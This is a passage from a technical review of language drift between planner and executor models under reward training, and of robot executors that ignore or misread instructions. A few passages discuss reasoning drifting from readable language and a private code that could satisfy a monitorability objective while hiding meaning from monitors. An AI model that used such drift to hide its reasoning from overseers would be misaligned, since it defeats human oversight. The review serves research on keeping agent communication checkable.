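A pair is always right when both numbers are 1 or both are 0, but when both are 0, "push red" means push blue.

Training moves each number in the direction that raises P(right). With very small steps, and leaving out a constant that only affects the speed, this gives two equations:

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½

dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

The planner gets better at naming the right button as long as the executor obeys more than half the time, and the executor becomes more obedient as long as the planner is right more than half the time. Adding the equations gives dS/dt = S, where S = θ_I + θ_E − 1, so S grows exponentially in magnitude and keeps its initial sign. The difference between θ_I and θ_E shrinks. Both therefore end at 1 if their initial sum is more than 1, and at 0 if it is less.

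Take a start of θ_I = 0.3 and θ_E = 0.6. The executor begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, but the sum is only 0.9. Until one of the numbers reaches 0, the solution is:

θ_I(t) = ½ − 0.05eᵗ − 0.15e⁻ᵗ

θ_E(t) = ½ − 0.05eᵗ + 0.15e⁻ᵗ

| Training time | θ_I | θ_E | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
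| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The planner improves a little at first, but the executor loses the instructions' ordinary meaning before the planner is right more than half the time. From then on, each level adapts to the other's reversed usage. The success rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

In this example, the planner starts at 0.3, so it names the wrong button 70% of the time. An executor then earns more reward by disobeying it, which reverses what the instructions mean. If the planner and executor both start above ½, the meanings never reverse in this model.

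### Two tasks and one executor

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the opposite rule, blue for the triangle and red for the square. Each task has its own planner, and both planners share one executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that each planner sends "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. In the second task those are the wrong messages, so θ₂ should fall to 0. The equations become:

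dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)

dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)

dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

Suppose both planners start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6 again. The first planner is usually wrong, which pushes the executor towards disobedience. The second planner, with the same habits, is right 70% of the time, which pushes the executor equally hard towards obedience, so the executor doesn't move at first. But it already obeys slightly more often than not, so θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls. This makes θ₁ − θ₂ positive, and the executor moves to 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the planners start at the same value and the executor starts above ½.

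This result depends on the planners starting alike. Under the same equations, if the first planner started at 0.2 and the second at 0.4, with the executor at 0.6, the meanings would reverse. The two tasks are also exact opposites, which is rare in practice. And because the model has one number per level, it can't describe an executor that always pushes red, or one that changes the meaning of only one word. The proof shows how variety in the tasks can protect meanings, but not how much it protects them in a real agent.

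### Reward training in MiniRTS

In MiniRTS, the planner and executor were first trained by imitation, then on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. Each opponent was a scripted program that massed one type of unit. To create extra tasks, Jacob and colleagues changed which units are strong against which. In one variant, swordmen and spearmen swap attack strengths, and so do archers and dragons. Each set of rules had its own planner, and three sets shared one executor.

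The table gives win rates under the original rules. In the last column, the executor works with the planner from before reward training, which still uses words much as the human players did.

| Training of the executor | With its own planner (%) | With the imitation planner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Reward, one set of rules | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Reward, three sets of rules | 76.5 | 60.7 |
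| Reward, one set of rules, three times as many games | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| Reward, three sets of rules, three times as many games | 90.6 | 67.2 |

An executor that has changed the meanings of words should do badly with a planner that hasn't. With the unfamiliar planner, the executor trained on three sets of rules won 60.7% of its games, and the executor trained on one set won 48.4%. But the executor trained on three sets had played three times as many games in total. When the other executor played as many, it won 59.2%. In three further tests with planners trained for other rules, the same adjustment reduced the lead from 13–15 points to 2–4. Much of the apparent benefit of training on several sets of rules could therefore come from extra practice, though a small advantage remained in every test.

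Win rates also combine the effects of language and skill, since a stronger executor wins more with any planner. Jacob and colleagues therefore measured the meanings more directly. They gave the executor randomly chosen instructions that named a unit, such as "build a spearman", and recorded which unit it built when it built one. They tabulated the units named against the units built, so entries off the diagonal are mismatches. These entries added up to 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. Each named unit can contribute at most 1, so if the table covers seven units, the executor built the wrong one about 43% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second.

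Reward training may not have caused all of these mismatches. The instructions were random, so some were probably impossible to follow in the given position, such as an order for archers when there was no workshop. Jacob and colleagues also don't report how many mismatches the executor had before reward training.

The meanings of some words shifted more than others. "Swordman" moved towards "spearman", and Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that produced spearmen when told to produce swordmen would win a little more often, so training would reinforce the mistake. This fits the small model, in which an executor learns to disobey a planner whose orders are poor. The variant in which the two units swap attack strengths may have limited the shift, because misreading "swordman" should help less there.

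### Perfect English with another meaning

This planner chose from 500 fixed, well-formed sentences, so no amount of training could lead it to write "build build swordman" or invent a word. A fixed list therefore prevents structural drift, in which messages stop being proper language. Semantic drift is still possible, because the executor can change what it does in response to each sentence. Someone who had approved all 500 sentences before training would find them unchanged afterwards, but could still be wrong about what "build a swordman" would produce.

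Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found drift even when every available message was human-written and true. In their game, a speaker (the planner) describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener (the executor) has to pick the right one. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When reward training adjusted only the speaker's choice of caption, the listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did 92% of the time. When training also changed the networks that both agents use to process images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

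In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only have guessed which scene was meant, but the listener chose correctly. The sentence had apparently taken on some further meaning for the two agents, perhaps a yellow hat or even the brightness of the image. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, because the sentence is fluent and accurate but the agents use it to convey something a person wouldn't take from it. They reserve the term semantic drift for messages that no longer describe the target correctly.

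A planner with a closed list could learn to do the same. It might choose "attack" in one kind of position and "attack now" in another, and the executor could learn a different manoeuvre for each. Both instructions would be accurate, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the difference in wording mattered.

### What free generation adds to the risk

Free generation adds structural drift, and it gives the agent many more words to reuse. Lazaridou and colleagues compared speakers that write their own messages with speakers that pick from sentences supplied by a frozen captioning network. These are the success rates on the harder pairs of scenes:

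| Speaker | With the listener it trained with (%) | With people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes captions, no reward training | 77 | 78 |
| Writes, trained on reward | 82 | 62 |
| Writes, trained on reward with a penalty for drift | 79 | 69 |
| Picks among 20 captions from the frozen network | 92 | 81 |
| Picks among the same, using a model of the listener | 83 | 86 |
| Invents its own code, no English training | 98 | 50 |

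Each result with people comes from 400 judgments, so the standard errors are about 2 points. Reward training made the speakers that wrote their own messages worse at communicating with people. One produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. The speakers that picked from captions stayed grammatical, though one used "tree" to mean the ground.

The 20 captions were new for every scene, so this design doesn't use a fixed list. A frozen network writes candidate sentences, and only the choice among them is trained on reward. A planner built this way could issue sentences nobody had listed in advance, and reward training wouldn't change its grammar. At least one caption has to be useful, though, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when the frozen network knows little about the task.

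*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) shows how a freely writing agent can give a word a new meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela trained two translators together, one from French to English and the other from that English to German, and rewarded them for good German. The first translator corresponds to the planner, and its English is the message. In one pair, the first translator came to use "punk" for "child". It wrote "punk" 15 times in 35 examples where the human English had "child", although no training text connected the two words. The second translator turned "punk" into the German word for child, so the German was often right.

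A fixed list of sensible instructions limits which words can take on a new meaning, since it wouldn't contain "punk". But training on reward can still change the meaning of words the list has to include, such as "swordman".

Broken grammar at least makes drift easier to notice. Anyone reading the English message "a old teaching black watching on the table" can tell that something has gone wrong, whereas a sentence from a fixed list still reads normally after its meaning has drifted.

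### Penalties for strange English, and pictures

Lee and colleagues tested two ways to keep the English intact, alone and together. The first adds a term to the reward that scores how probable the English sentence is under a separate language model. The second uses images. Each sentence in the data describes a photograph, and a separate network scores how well the English message matches it. With both terms, the first translator's reward is:

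R = log P(German | English message) + β₁ · log P(English message) + β₂ · log P(photograph | English message)

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A fall in the English score indicates drift.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
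| Both, with images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with that language model and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Both, with a language model of captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with that language model and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The language model accounts for most of the improvement in the English score, and it helps more when trained on similar text. Images alone make little difference to that score, perhaps because BLEU mostly measures wording, but adding them to a language model raises it by another one or two points. None of these additions reduced performance on the task, and the German improved in every case.

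A language-model term rewards ordinary sentences, whether or not they are correct. With only the Wikipedia language model, the translator wrote slightly more probable English than it did with images added, but its translations were further from the right meaning. It also put many quotation marks in its captions because they are common in Wikipedia text. The translator wrote "punk" for "child" less often with the language model, but stopped only when images were added too. A language-model term would do almost nothing for a planner with a fixed list of instructions, since every sentence on the list is already good English.

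Lazaridou and colleagues penalized the speaker for moving its word probabilities away from those it had before reward training. The penalty raised success with people from 62% to 69%, but the speaker without reward training reached 78%.

The image term could help with semantic drift in an agent, but it would have to check actions rather than messages. In the translation game, it tests whether the message fits what the first translator was describing. In MiniRTS, the meaning of "swordman" changed in the executor, so a comparable check would score how well the units the executor trained matched the instruction.

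### Learning from a copy that is allowed to drift

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let drift begin in a temporary copy. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Copy both translators.
2. Train the copies on reward for a limited time.
3. Have the copied first translator write English for a set of French sentences, and train the original first translator briefly to imitate it.
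4. Train the original second translator on reward so that it adapts to the first, which stays fixed.

The idea is that a briefly trained imitator learns the copy's regular habits but not its oddities. In most rounds, a pretrained language model did assign the imitator's English a higher probability than the copy's.

On the same translation game, ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score where it had started. Mixing human translations into the reward training also preserved the English when the share of human text was large, but the German score was then 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. With a small share, the English still drifted.

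The method protects the English only while it is running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it and continued with ordinary reward training, the English began to deteriorate at once while the German kept improving. The method also improved fluency more than meaning. The messages became more probable as English, but an image-matching network was no better than before at using them to find the right photograph.

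In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in both approaches. Mixing in human text worked for about 150,000 steps, but the English collapsed when the reward and the human text began to pull the network in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its translator assigned lower probabilities to real human translations. Training the copy on human text as well gave the best English score of the methods they compared.

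These methods protect the first agent's messages, but the fourth step trains the second agent on reward without restricting how it interprets the words. In MiniRTS, an executor could therefore still learn to produce spearmen when told "swordman".

### Freezing one level

A simpler remedy is to stop training one of the two levels. Suppose the executor in the small game stays fixed at θ_E = 0.6. The planner's equation is then dθ_I/dt = 0.1, so the planner learns to name the right button every time and the words keep their ordinary meanings. But the executor never improves, so the pair is right only 60% of the time, while the drifting pair reached 100% from the same start.

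Freezing the planner instead can cause the executor to learn to do the opposite of what it is told. This happens with θ_I fixed at 0.3, where the executor's equation is dθ_E/dt = −0.2. The order of training therefore matters when developers alternate between the levels. If the planner trains first, both levels end with the ordinary meanings. If the executor trains first and for long enough, it learns the reversed meanings, and the planner then adapts to them.

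Lazaridou and colleagues tested a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. Freezing the listener raised success with people from 69% to 75% for a speaker that wrote freely with a penalty, and from 81% to 86% for one that picked from captions. Success fell from 71% to 68% for a third speaker, which wrote freely and also trained on human captions throughout. Both speakers that wrote freely remained below the 78% reached by the speaker without reward training. A planner that writes freely can still drift in structure when its executor is frozen, if odd phrases happen to produce useful behaviour.

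In the translation studies, freezing the first agent reduced the improvement in the German translations. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, they improved by 6 points with the first agent frozen and by 8 when both agents trained. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, they improved by 5 points with the first agent frozen and by 11 when both trained.

### Planners built on language models

Developers now train language-model planners on reward in several of these ways. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the planner, keeping its executors frozen, and partly rewards it for writing well-formed, executable plans. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the executor with the planner frozen, then trains the planner with the executor frozen. In the small game, that order is safe only if the planner already gives mostly good instructions, which a pretrained language model may well do. *PilotRL* (2025)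 trains plan writing and plan following in separate stages, then optimises them together, so drift could occur in that last stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, a commercial system whose planner learned by reinforcement to direct up to 100 other agents.

Some systems do not use readable messages. In *Learning to Communicate* (2026), agents pass plans to one another as internal network states, and one agent is prompted to write out the plan it received. A person reading that text would see the agent's account of the message, not the message itself.

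These projects aim mainly at better performance. More direct evidence of drift comes from the reasoning that a single language model writes before it answers. The model continues from this text, so the text has much the same role as an instruction between two levels. When the reward depends only on the answer, any reasoning that leads to the right answer gets the same reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that there is then no upper limit on the reasoning's distance from human language, though there is one when the model trains on written-out reasoning. As an example of this drift, they reproduce a passage of reasoning from GPT-5, a 2025 model, that includes the line "Ear illusions."

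Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with reward in some runs and human-written solutions in others. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer the model would give. The reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow in Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference in Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, so they conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only three models and one set of problems.

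Separate reward-trained runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at interpreting each other's reasoning than separate runs trained on human solutions were. Each reward-trained run drifted in a different direction. For a two-level agent, this suggests that a planner from one run may interpret another run's plans poorly, even if both trained on the same tasks.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can reach. The theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance, because their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that always gave the right answer would count as far from human language, even if it reasoned in plain English, because people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller argue that on problems people can't solve, the reasoning has to change too, but it could change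 by containing better arguments in ordinary words. They didn't test the theorem experimentally.

Other results suggest that keeping the text readable can reduce performance only slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained on reward increasingly mixed languages during training. A reward for staying in one language prevented this, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding. Like the language-model penalty, this reward controls the form of the text and not its meaning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reward training can even make reasoning more informative to a monitor, but much less so when the training problems are hard.

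*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) directly trains models to produce reasoning that reveals more about their output. In its tests, monitors recovered information that earlier training had obscured. In principle, a private code could also meet this objective, since the second translator got as much information from "punk" as it would have from "child". The method therefore still needs a check that the words mean what an outside reader thinks they mean.

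### Testing words again after training

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a check of this kind. Two agents respond to the same events, and the method certifies a term only if their use of it differs by less than a set amount. The agents then use only certified terms to make decisions, and later tests detect terms whose use has changed. With fine-tuned language models, this reduced disagreement by 51%. A planner and executor can still agree on a term if their use of it has drifted together, so one side of the comparison should be a person or a model that took no part in the reward training.

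A fixed list of instructions makes such tests easier. After each round of training, a developer can run all 500 instructions in positions where they are possible and compare the results with earlier ones. "Build a swordman" would fail the test if it began to produce spearmen. With a planner that writes freely, a developer can test only individual words and common phrases. Restricting the planner to words that have passed would keep most of its freedom to combine them, but a phrase can acquire a private meaning even if each of its words keeps its original meaning.

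## Whether the executor does what the instruction says

An executor that has never trained on reward can still fail to follow its instruction. Suppose there are two identical bowls, one on a cabinet and one on a stove, and the planner writes "pick up the bowl on the cabinet", but the robot fails. It may have reached for the right bowl and dropped it. It may have taken the bowl on the stove because it always did so in this scene during training, whatever the instruction. The word "cabinet" may never have appeared in its training. Or the robot may already have been reaching for the stove when the instruction arrived, and continued.

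All four appear as the same failure in a success rate, or in a comparison of planned with executed success like SayCan's. To tell them apart, researchers record which object the robot touches as well as whether it finishes the task, and they change the words of the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

### The executor matters more than the planner's size

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues measured how much each level contributes. The planner in their control loop receives the task, the current images, a record of earlier steps and, in some set-ups, a written description of the scene. The table gives success rates in simulation and, in the last column, the number of fruits a real robot put on the plate of matching colour.

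| System | Short tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) | Indirect requests (%) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 69.6 | 25.3 | 50.9 | 3 of 15 |
| With a plain planner | 69.6 | 40.6 | 66.5 | 9 of 15 |
| With the best planner set-up | 78.2 | 67.1 | 80.9 | 12 of 15 |

The indirect requests describe an object without naming it, as in "the sourest fruit". The real robot had none of the simulator's contact data, so its best set-up used object positions found in the images instead.

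Larger planners did no better than smaller ones. On long tasks with reasoning on, the smallest Gemini 2.5 model reached 58% and the largest reached 53%. In a second test with other models, a planner with 4 billion parameters reached 76% and one with 32 billion reached 73%. Letting the planner reason before it answered helped more than making it larger, raising the smallest Gemini model from 49% to 58%.

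Changing the executor had much larger effects, and fine-tuning it can make it worse at carrying out a planner's instructions. With the planner fixed, a larger executor completed 52% of long tasks and a smaller one 41%. When the team fine-tuned the smaller one on demonstrations from the simulator used in the tests, its completion rate fell to 7.5%. In the second test, fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction cut success from 73.3% to 32.0%. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues attribute both falls to the executor becoming less responsive to other commands, or even to slight rewordings.

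The planner can adapt to its executor to some extent. When a model summarised ten earlier episodes into notes on what the executor could do, success on long tasks rose from 52% to 60%.

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues also replaced the trained executor with a script that checks the planner's sentence for certain verbs and nouns. If it finds them, it carries out the command almost perfectly, using exact positions from the simulator. Otherwise it does nothing. With this script, the best planner set-up completed about 95% of a set of hard, long tasks, but the worst completed almost none, so a reliable executor doesn't make up for a poor planner.

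The script is a good model of a closed interface because only the listed words have an effect, whatever sentence the planner writes. An unsuitable sentence produces no movement, which the planner can notice, whereas a trained executor usually moves anyway. But if the script checks only for a verb and a noun, it could still do the opposite of what the instruction says, such as picking up the mug in response to "don't pick up the mug".

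### When the scene decides

The simplest test of whether an executor uses its instructions is to take them away. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* on the four groups of tasks in LIBERO. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the other groups, the robot can infer more of the task from the scene. Each cell gives the success rate with the instruction and then without it. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

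| Executor | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 / 83 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 10 | 95 / 85 |
| π0 | 97 / 28 | 99 / 27 | 96 / 3 | 85 / 16 |
| π0.5 | 99 / 68 | 98 / 57 | 98 / 10 | 92 / 72 |

OpenVLA-OFT picked up the right object just as often without being told which one. Separate training on each group of tasks could explain this, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found the same pattern in a single policy trained on all four groups. With unreadable instructions, that policy succeeded 100% of the time on Object and 10% on Goal. The results on Goal show that *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) drew too strong a conclusion when it said the model behaves as if it had no language input. It had reported a large drop only on the long tasks.

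The rates also vary between models and between studies. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT had a 96% success rate on the Object tasks when given an empty instruction, compared with 32% for π0.5 and 0% for the smaller SmolVLA. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), random sentences lowered the success rates of all four policies tested.

An executor that completes the task when the instruction is blank isn't necessarily at fault. If a scene has only ever been paired with one task, doing that task is reasonable. Asking for a different task that is possible in the same scene is a more informative test. Fang, Feng and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks, some with objects that had only been part of the background and some with objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

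| Executor | Touched the named object (%) | Completed the new task (%) | Completed the old task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

If a planner gave π0.5 one of these instructions, the robot would usually perform a different task competently. Lack of skill explains only part of this, because in many cases π0.5 could do the new task once the familiar object was gone. When the researchers removed the object that the robot had trained on from one set of the new tasks and kept the instructions the same, its success rose from 24% to 54%.

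The words can also mislead an executor that does use them. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a robot had to fetch a can of alphabet soup that was no longer in its usual place. In 29 of 50 attempts, the hand first closed where the soup had stood in training, because the robot had learned to associate the object's name with that place. When the researchers kept the instruction from directly reaching the part of the network that produces movements, this happened in only 9 attempts, and the number in which the hand reached the actual can rose from 21 to 41. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that closed its hand on empty air where a bottle of salad dressing normally stood.

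To find out which words affect the movement, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions for recorded scenes and measured the effect inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Swapping "left" and "right" had a strong effect on both models, while replacing an object's name with the name of something not in the scene had comparatively little. The study didn't run a robot, but the result suggests that an executor told to pick up a missing object may well pick up a different one.

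The same problem occurs in driving. In one case in *Language2Drive* (2026), the model's text described a lane change while the car stayed in its lane.

Fang, Feng and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of the words without retraining the executor. Their method computes the action twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

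Suppose the hand would move 4 cm left without an instruction and 2 cm left when told to fetch something on the right. With ω = 1.5, it moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3, it moves 2 cm right. If the two actions are identical, no value of ω helps. When ω was 1.5 and a separate network produced the action without an instruction, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13% to 22%, and the rate at which it did the old task fell from 61% to 36%.

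A few demonstrations of the neglected tasks can help more. On a real robot, π0.5 trained with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene completed 3 of 40 attempts at four other tasks. With two demonstrations of each of those tasks, it completed 22 of 40. Collecting them is practical when developers know in advance which commands the planner will send.

### Wording outside the training data

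Researchers often fine-tune executors for LIBERO on ten sentences, one for each task in a group, and test them on the same ten. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, reworded the sentences. The original OpenVLA completed 86% of the Spatial tasks with the training sentences and 48% with paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell 10 points on the Goal tasks but barely fell on the groups where it hardly needed the instruction. An executor that performs about as well with paraphrases may therefore be ignoring the instruction.

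For this executor, a planner with a closed list has a clear advantage because it can always send the exact training sentence, while a planner that writes freely may send a paraphrase. Replacing each paraphrase with the nearest training sentence should recover most of the performance lost to paraphrasing, as long as the nearest sentence is the right one. Giving the executor several paraphrases and taking the most typical action recovered little, reaching 53%.

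Training on more varied wording largely solved the problem. Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA for about an hour more on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions. The model then did about as well on paraphrases as on the original instructions, even with kinds of wording left out of this training. After equally long training on the original instructions alone, it still did 32 points worse on paraphrases. The model trained on reworded instructions still depended on them as much as before, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring them.

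An unfamiliar word can also disrupt the executor's movement after it has chosen the right object. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, tested GR00T N1.7 with the two bowls from the opening example. They replaced "wooden cabinet" with words such as "sideboard" that weren't in the training instructions. The robot approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 attempts and never went to the other bowl, but it finished the task in only 169. With the original wording, it finished the task in all 50 attempts. When made-up words replaced "wooden cabinet", it approached the correct bowl in only 4 of 150 attempts, so it must have been using the synonyms' meaning.

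The robot that fumbled completed the same movement every time when the sentence said "wooden cabinet". Its failure would probably look like poor motor skill to someone watching, so a developer should repeat a failed command in its training wording before deciding that the skill needs more practice.

### A new instruction in the middle of a task

All these tests give one instruction at the start, but a planner sends a series. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, switched the instruction from one bowl to the other while the arm was moving. π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, and in 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later, at least 20 steps before the hand closed on the bowl. For switches between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 did the new task 1.2% of the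 time, finished the old one 71.9% of the time and otherwise got stuck.

Their explanation starts from the training data. Each recording has one instruction from beginning to end. Whenever the hand is just above the bowl on the stove, the instruction in the data is to fetch that bowl. Write g(o) for the only instruction that ever accompanies such an observation o. An executor that reads its instruction m can then be replaced, in these positions, by one that ignores it:

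E′(a | m, o) = E(a | g(o), o)

In every training example of this kind, m equals g(o), so the two executors give the same probabilities and have the same loss. More recordings of the same kind don't change this. The proof shows that imitation can't rule out an executor that ignores new instructions, though it doesn't show that every network will become one.

A further test fits this account. When the new instruction kept the same bowl but changed its destination, π0.5 followed it in all 48 trials up to step 40. Reaching for a bowl shows which bowl the robot will move, but not where the bowl will go.

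At step 20, the new instruction produced about 1% of the change in movement that the switch required, down from 93% at the start, but the network's attention to the instruction's words hardly fell. A developer who inspected only attention could wrongly conclude that the robot was using the instruction.

Waiting for the first task to finish doesn't solve the problem. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 71 pairs of tasks with different objects. All three executors were nearly perfect at the second task from its usual starting position.

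| When the new instruction came | π0.5 (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | GR00T N1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30, during the approach | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Step 60, usually with the object in hand | 23 | 3 | 12 |
| After the first task was complete | 25 | 2 | 3 |

The last row matters most for a two-level agent. Even if the planner waits for each step to finish, the hand starts the next task from a position where that task never started in training. Under these conditions on a real robot, π0.5 completed the second task in 6 of 35 attempts.

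π0.5 succeeds much more often if the arm is moved after a switch to a new task. Li, Liu and colleagues got 90% success by returning the arm to its starting position, and 93% by moving it to a position from which the robot had previously completed the new task. A planner could get much of this benefit from one extra command that resets the arm, like the one Gemini had in the tests of steerable policies.

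The problem is probably at its worst in these executors, because they learned from short, separate recordings that always began in a similar position. Recordings cut from long tasks, like those used to train Hi Robot, contain many changes from one step to the next. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 on examples of switching, and it followed 92% of late switches with no other help.

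A command to stop should go straight to the motors and never depend on the executor to carry it out. *DeRail* (2026), a study of switching in five robot policies, fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still". When the researchers gave this instruction in the middle of a task, the robot often kept moving, especially if its hand was already near an object.

### Training the words to match the movement

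The remedies so far change the executor or its position. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) instead trained the planner to write instructions that match what the executor does. Their robot pushes coloured blocks around a table, with a small version of Gemma 3 as the planner and SmolVLA as the executor.

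They first trained a separate network to score the match. It turns the image and the next eight steps of movement into one vector, v, and the instruction into another, t. In a batch of N recordings, each movement should be closer to its own instruction than to the others:

L = −log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ]

The number τ controls how sharply the network separates close matches from poor ones. If a movement has similarities of 0.8 to its own instruction and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. A second term does the same from instructions to movements, and a third keeps the vectors from all becoming alike.

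The planner and executor then produce several pairs of instruction and movement for the same scene. The scoring network picks the best pair and the worst. Training makes the planner more likely to write the instruction from the best pair, m⁺, than the one from the worst, m⁻:

L = −log σ( r(m⁺) − r(m⁻) − γ ), with r(m) = (β / length of m) · log I(m | o)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, γ is the margin by which the better instruction should outscore the worse one, and β sets the scale. Dividing by length avoids putting long instructions at a disadvantage.

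This training brought little measured improvement. The planner's instructions shared fewer words with the human ones than they did after ordinary supervised training, with one overlap score falling from 0.41 to 0.30. The average error in the movements went from 0.164 to 0.163, a change far smaller than the variation between examples. Neither measure shows directly whether words and movements agreed better, and the team didn't measure task success. The main advantage is that this stage needs no new human labels, although the scoring network had already learned from labelled recordings.

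The executor may have been too weak for a fair test, since better instructions could hardly have helped it. Even with the human-written instructions, its error was 0.158, and the direction of its movements was almost unrelated to that of the recorded ones.

The method also has a limitation that a stronger executor wouldn't remove. It trains only the planner, so the executor doesn't get better at following instructions. If the executor goes to a mushroom whenever it is told to fetch a hammer, the planner can raise its score by writing "reach for the mushroom". The log would then be accurate, but the robot still wouldn't fetch the hammer. A vague instruction such as "move the block" might also score well because it fits many movements. The score therefore needs to be used with a measure of whether the task gets done.

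### Testing a list and testing new sentences

A closed list lets a developer test every command, as it does when testing for drift. If a command works in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a command fails less than 5% of the time therefore takes 60 trials without a failure, or 33,060 trials in total for SayCan's 551 labels. Running that many trials is a lot of work on a real robot but easy in a fast simulator. The developer can then repair or remove the commands that fail and give the planner the measured success rates of the rest.

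These rates hold only for situations like those in the tests. The results on switching show that a command can be reliable from a standard start but fail after another command. The same 551 labels make 303,050 ordered pairs, and the scene can vary as well. Resetting the arm between commands removes one source of variation, which makes the individual tests more informative. Each test should also use a scene in which another familiar task is possible. Otherwise a command can pass even if the executor ignores its words.

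A developer can test only a sample of the sentences that a freely writing planner might produce. If the executor carries out 95% of the sampled sentences, it should do about as well on further sentences from the same planner and the same kinds of task. But that rate is a poor guide to any particular new sentence. In the test with the bowls, a single unfamiliar word lowered completion from 100% to 68%, and such a case could easily go unnoticed in the average over a large sample.

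The agent can also check each command as it runs, with a completion detector like the one Hu, Shridhar and colleagues used. Making 10% of the detector's judgments wrong did no harm, but success fell sharply when it often reported completion too early, because the planner moved on before the command was finished. When an instruction is new, its wording is unfamiliar to the detector as well. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) gave automatic judges the same robot behaviour with differently worded instructions. With one kind of rewording, two general-purpose models changed their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Judges trained specifically on robot behaviour were much more consistent.

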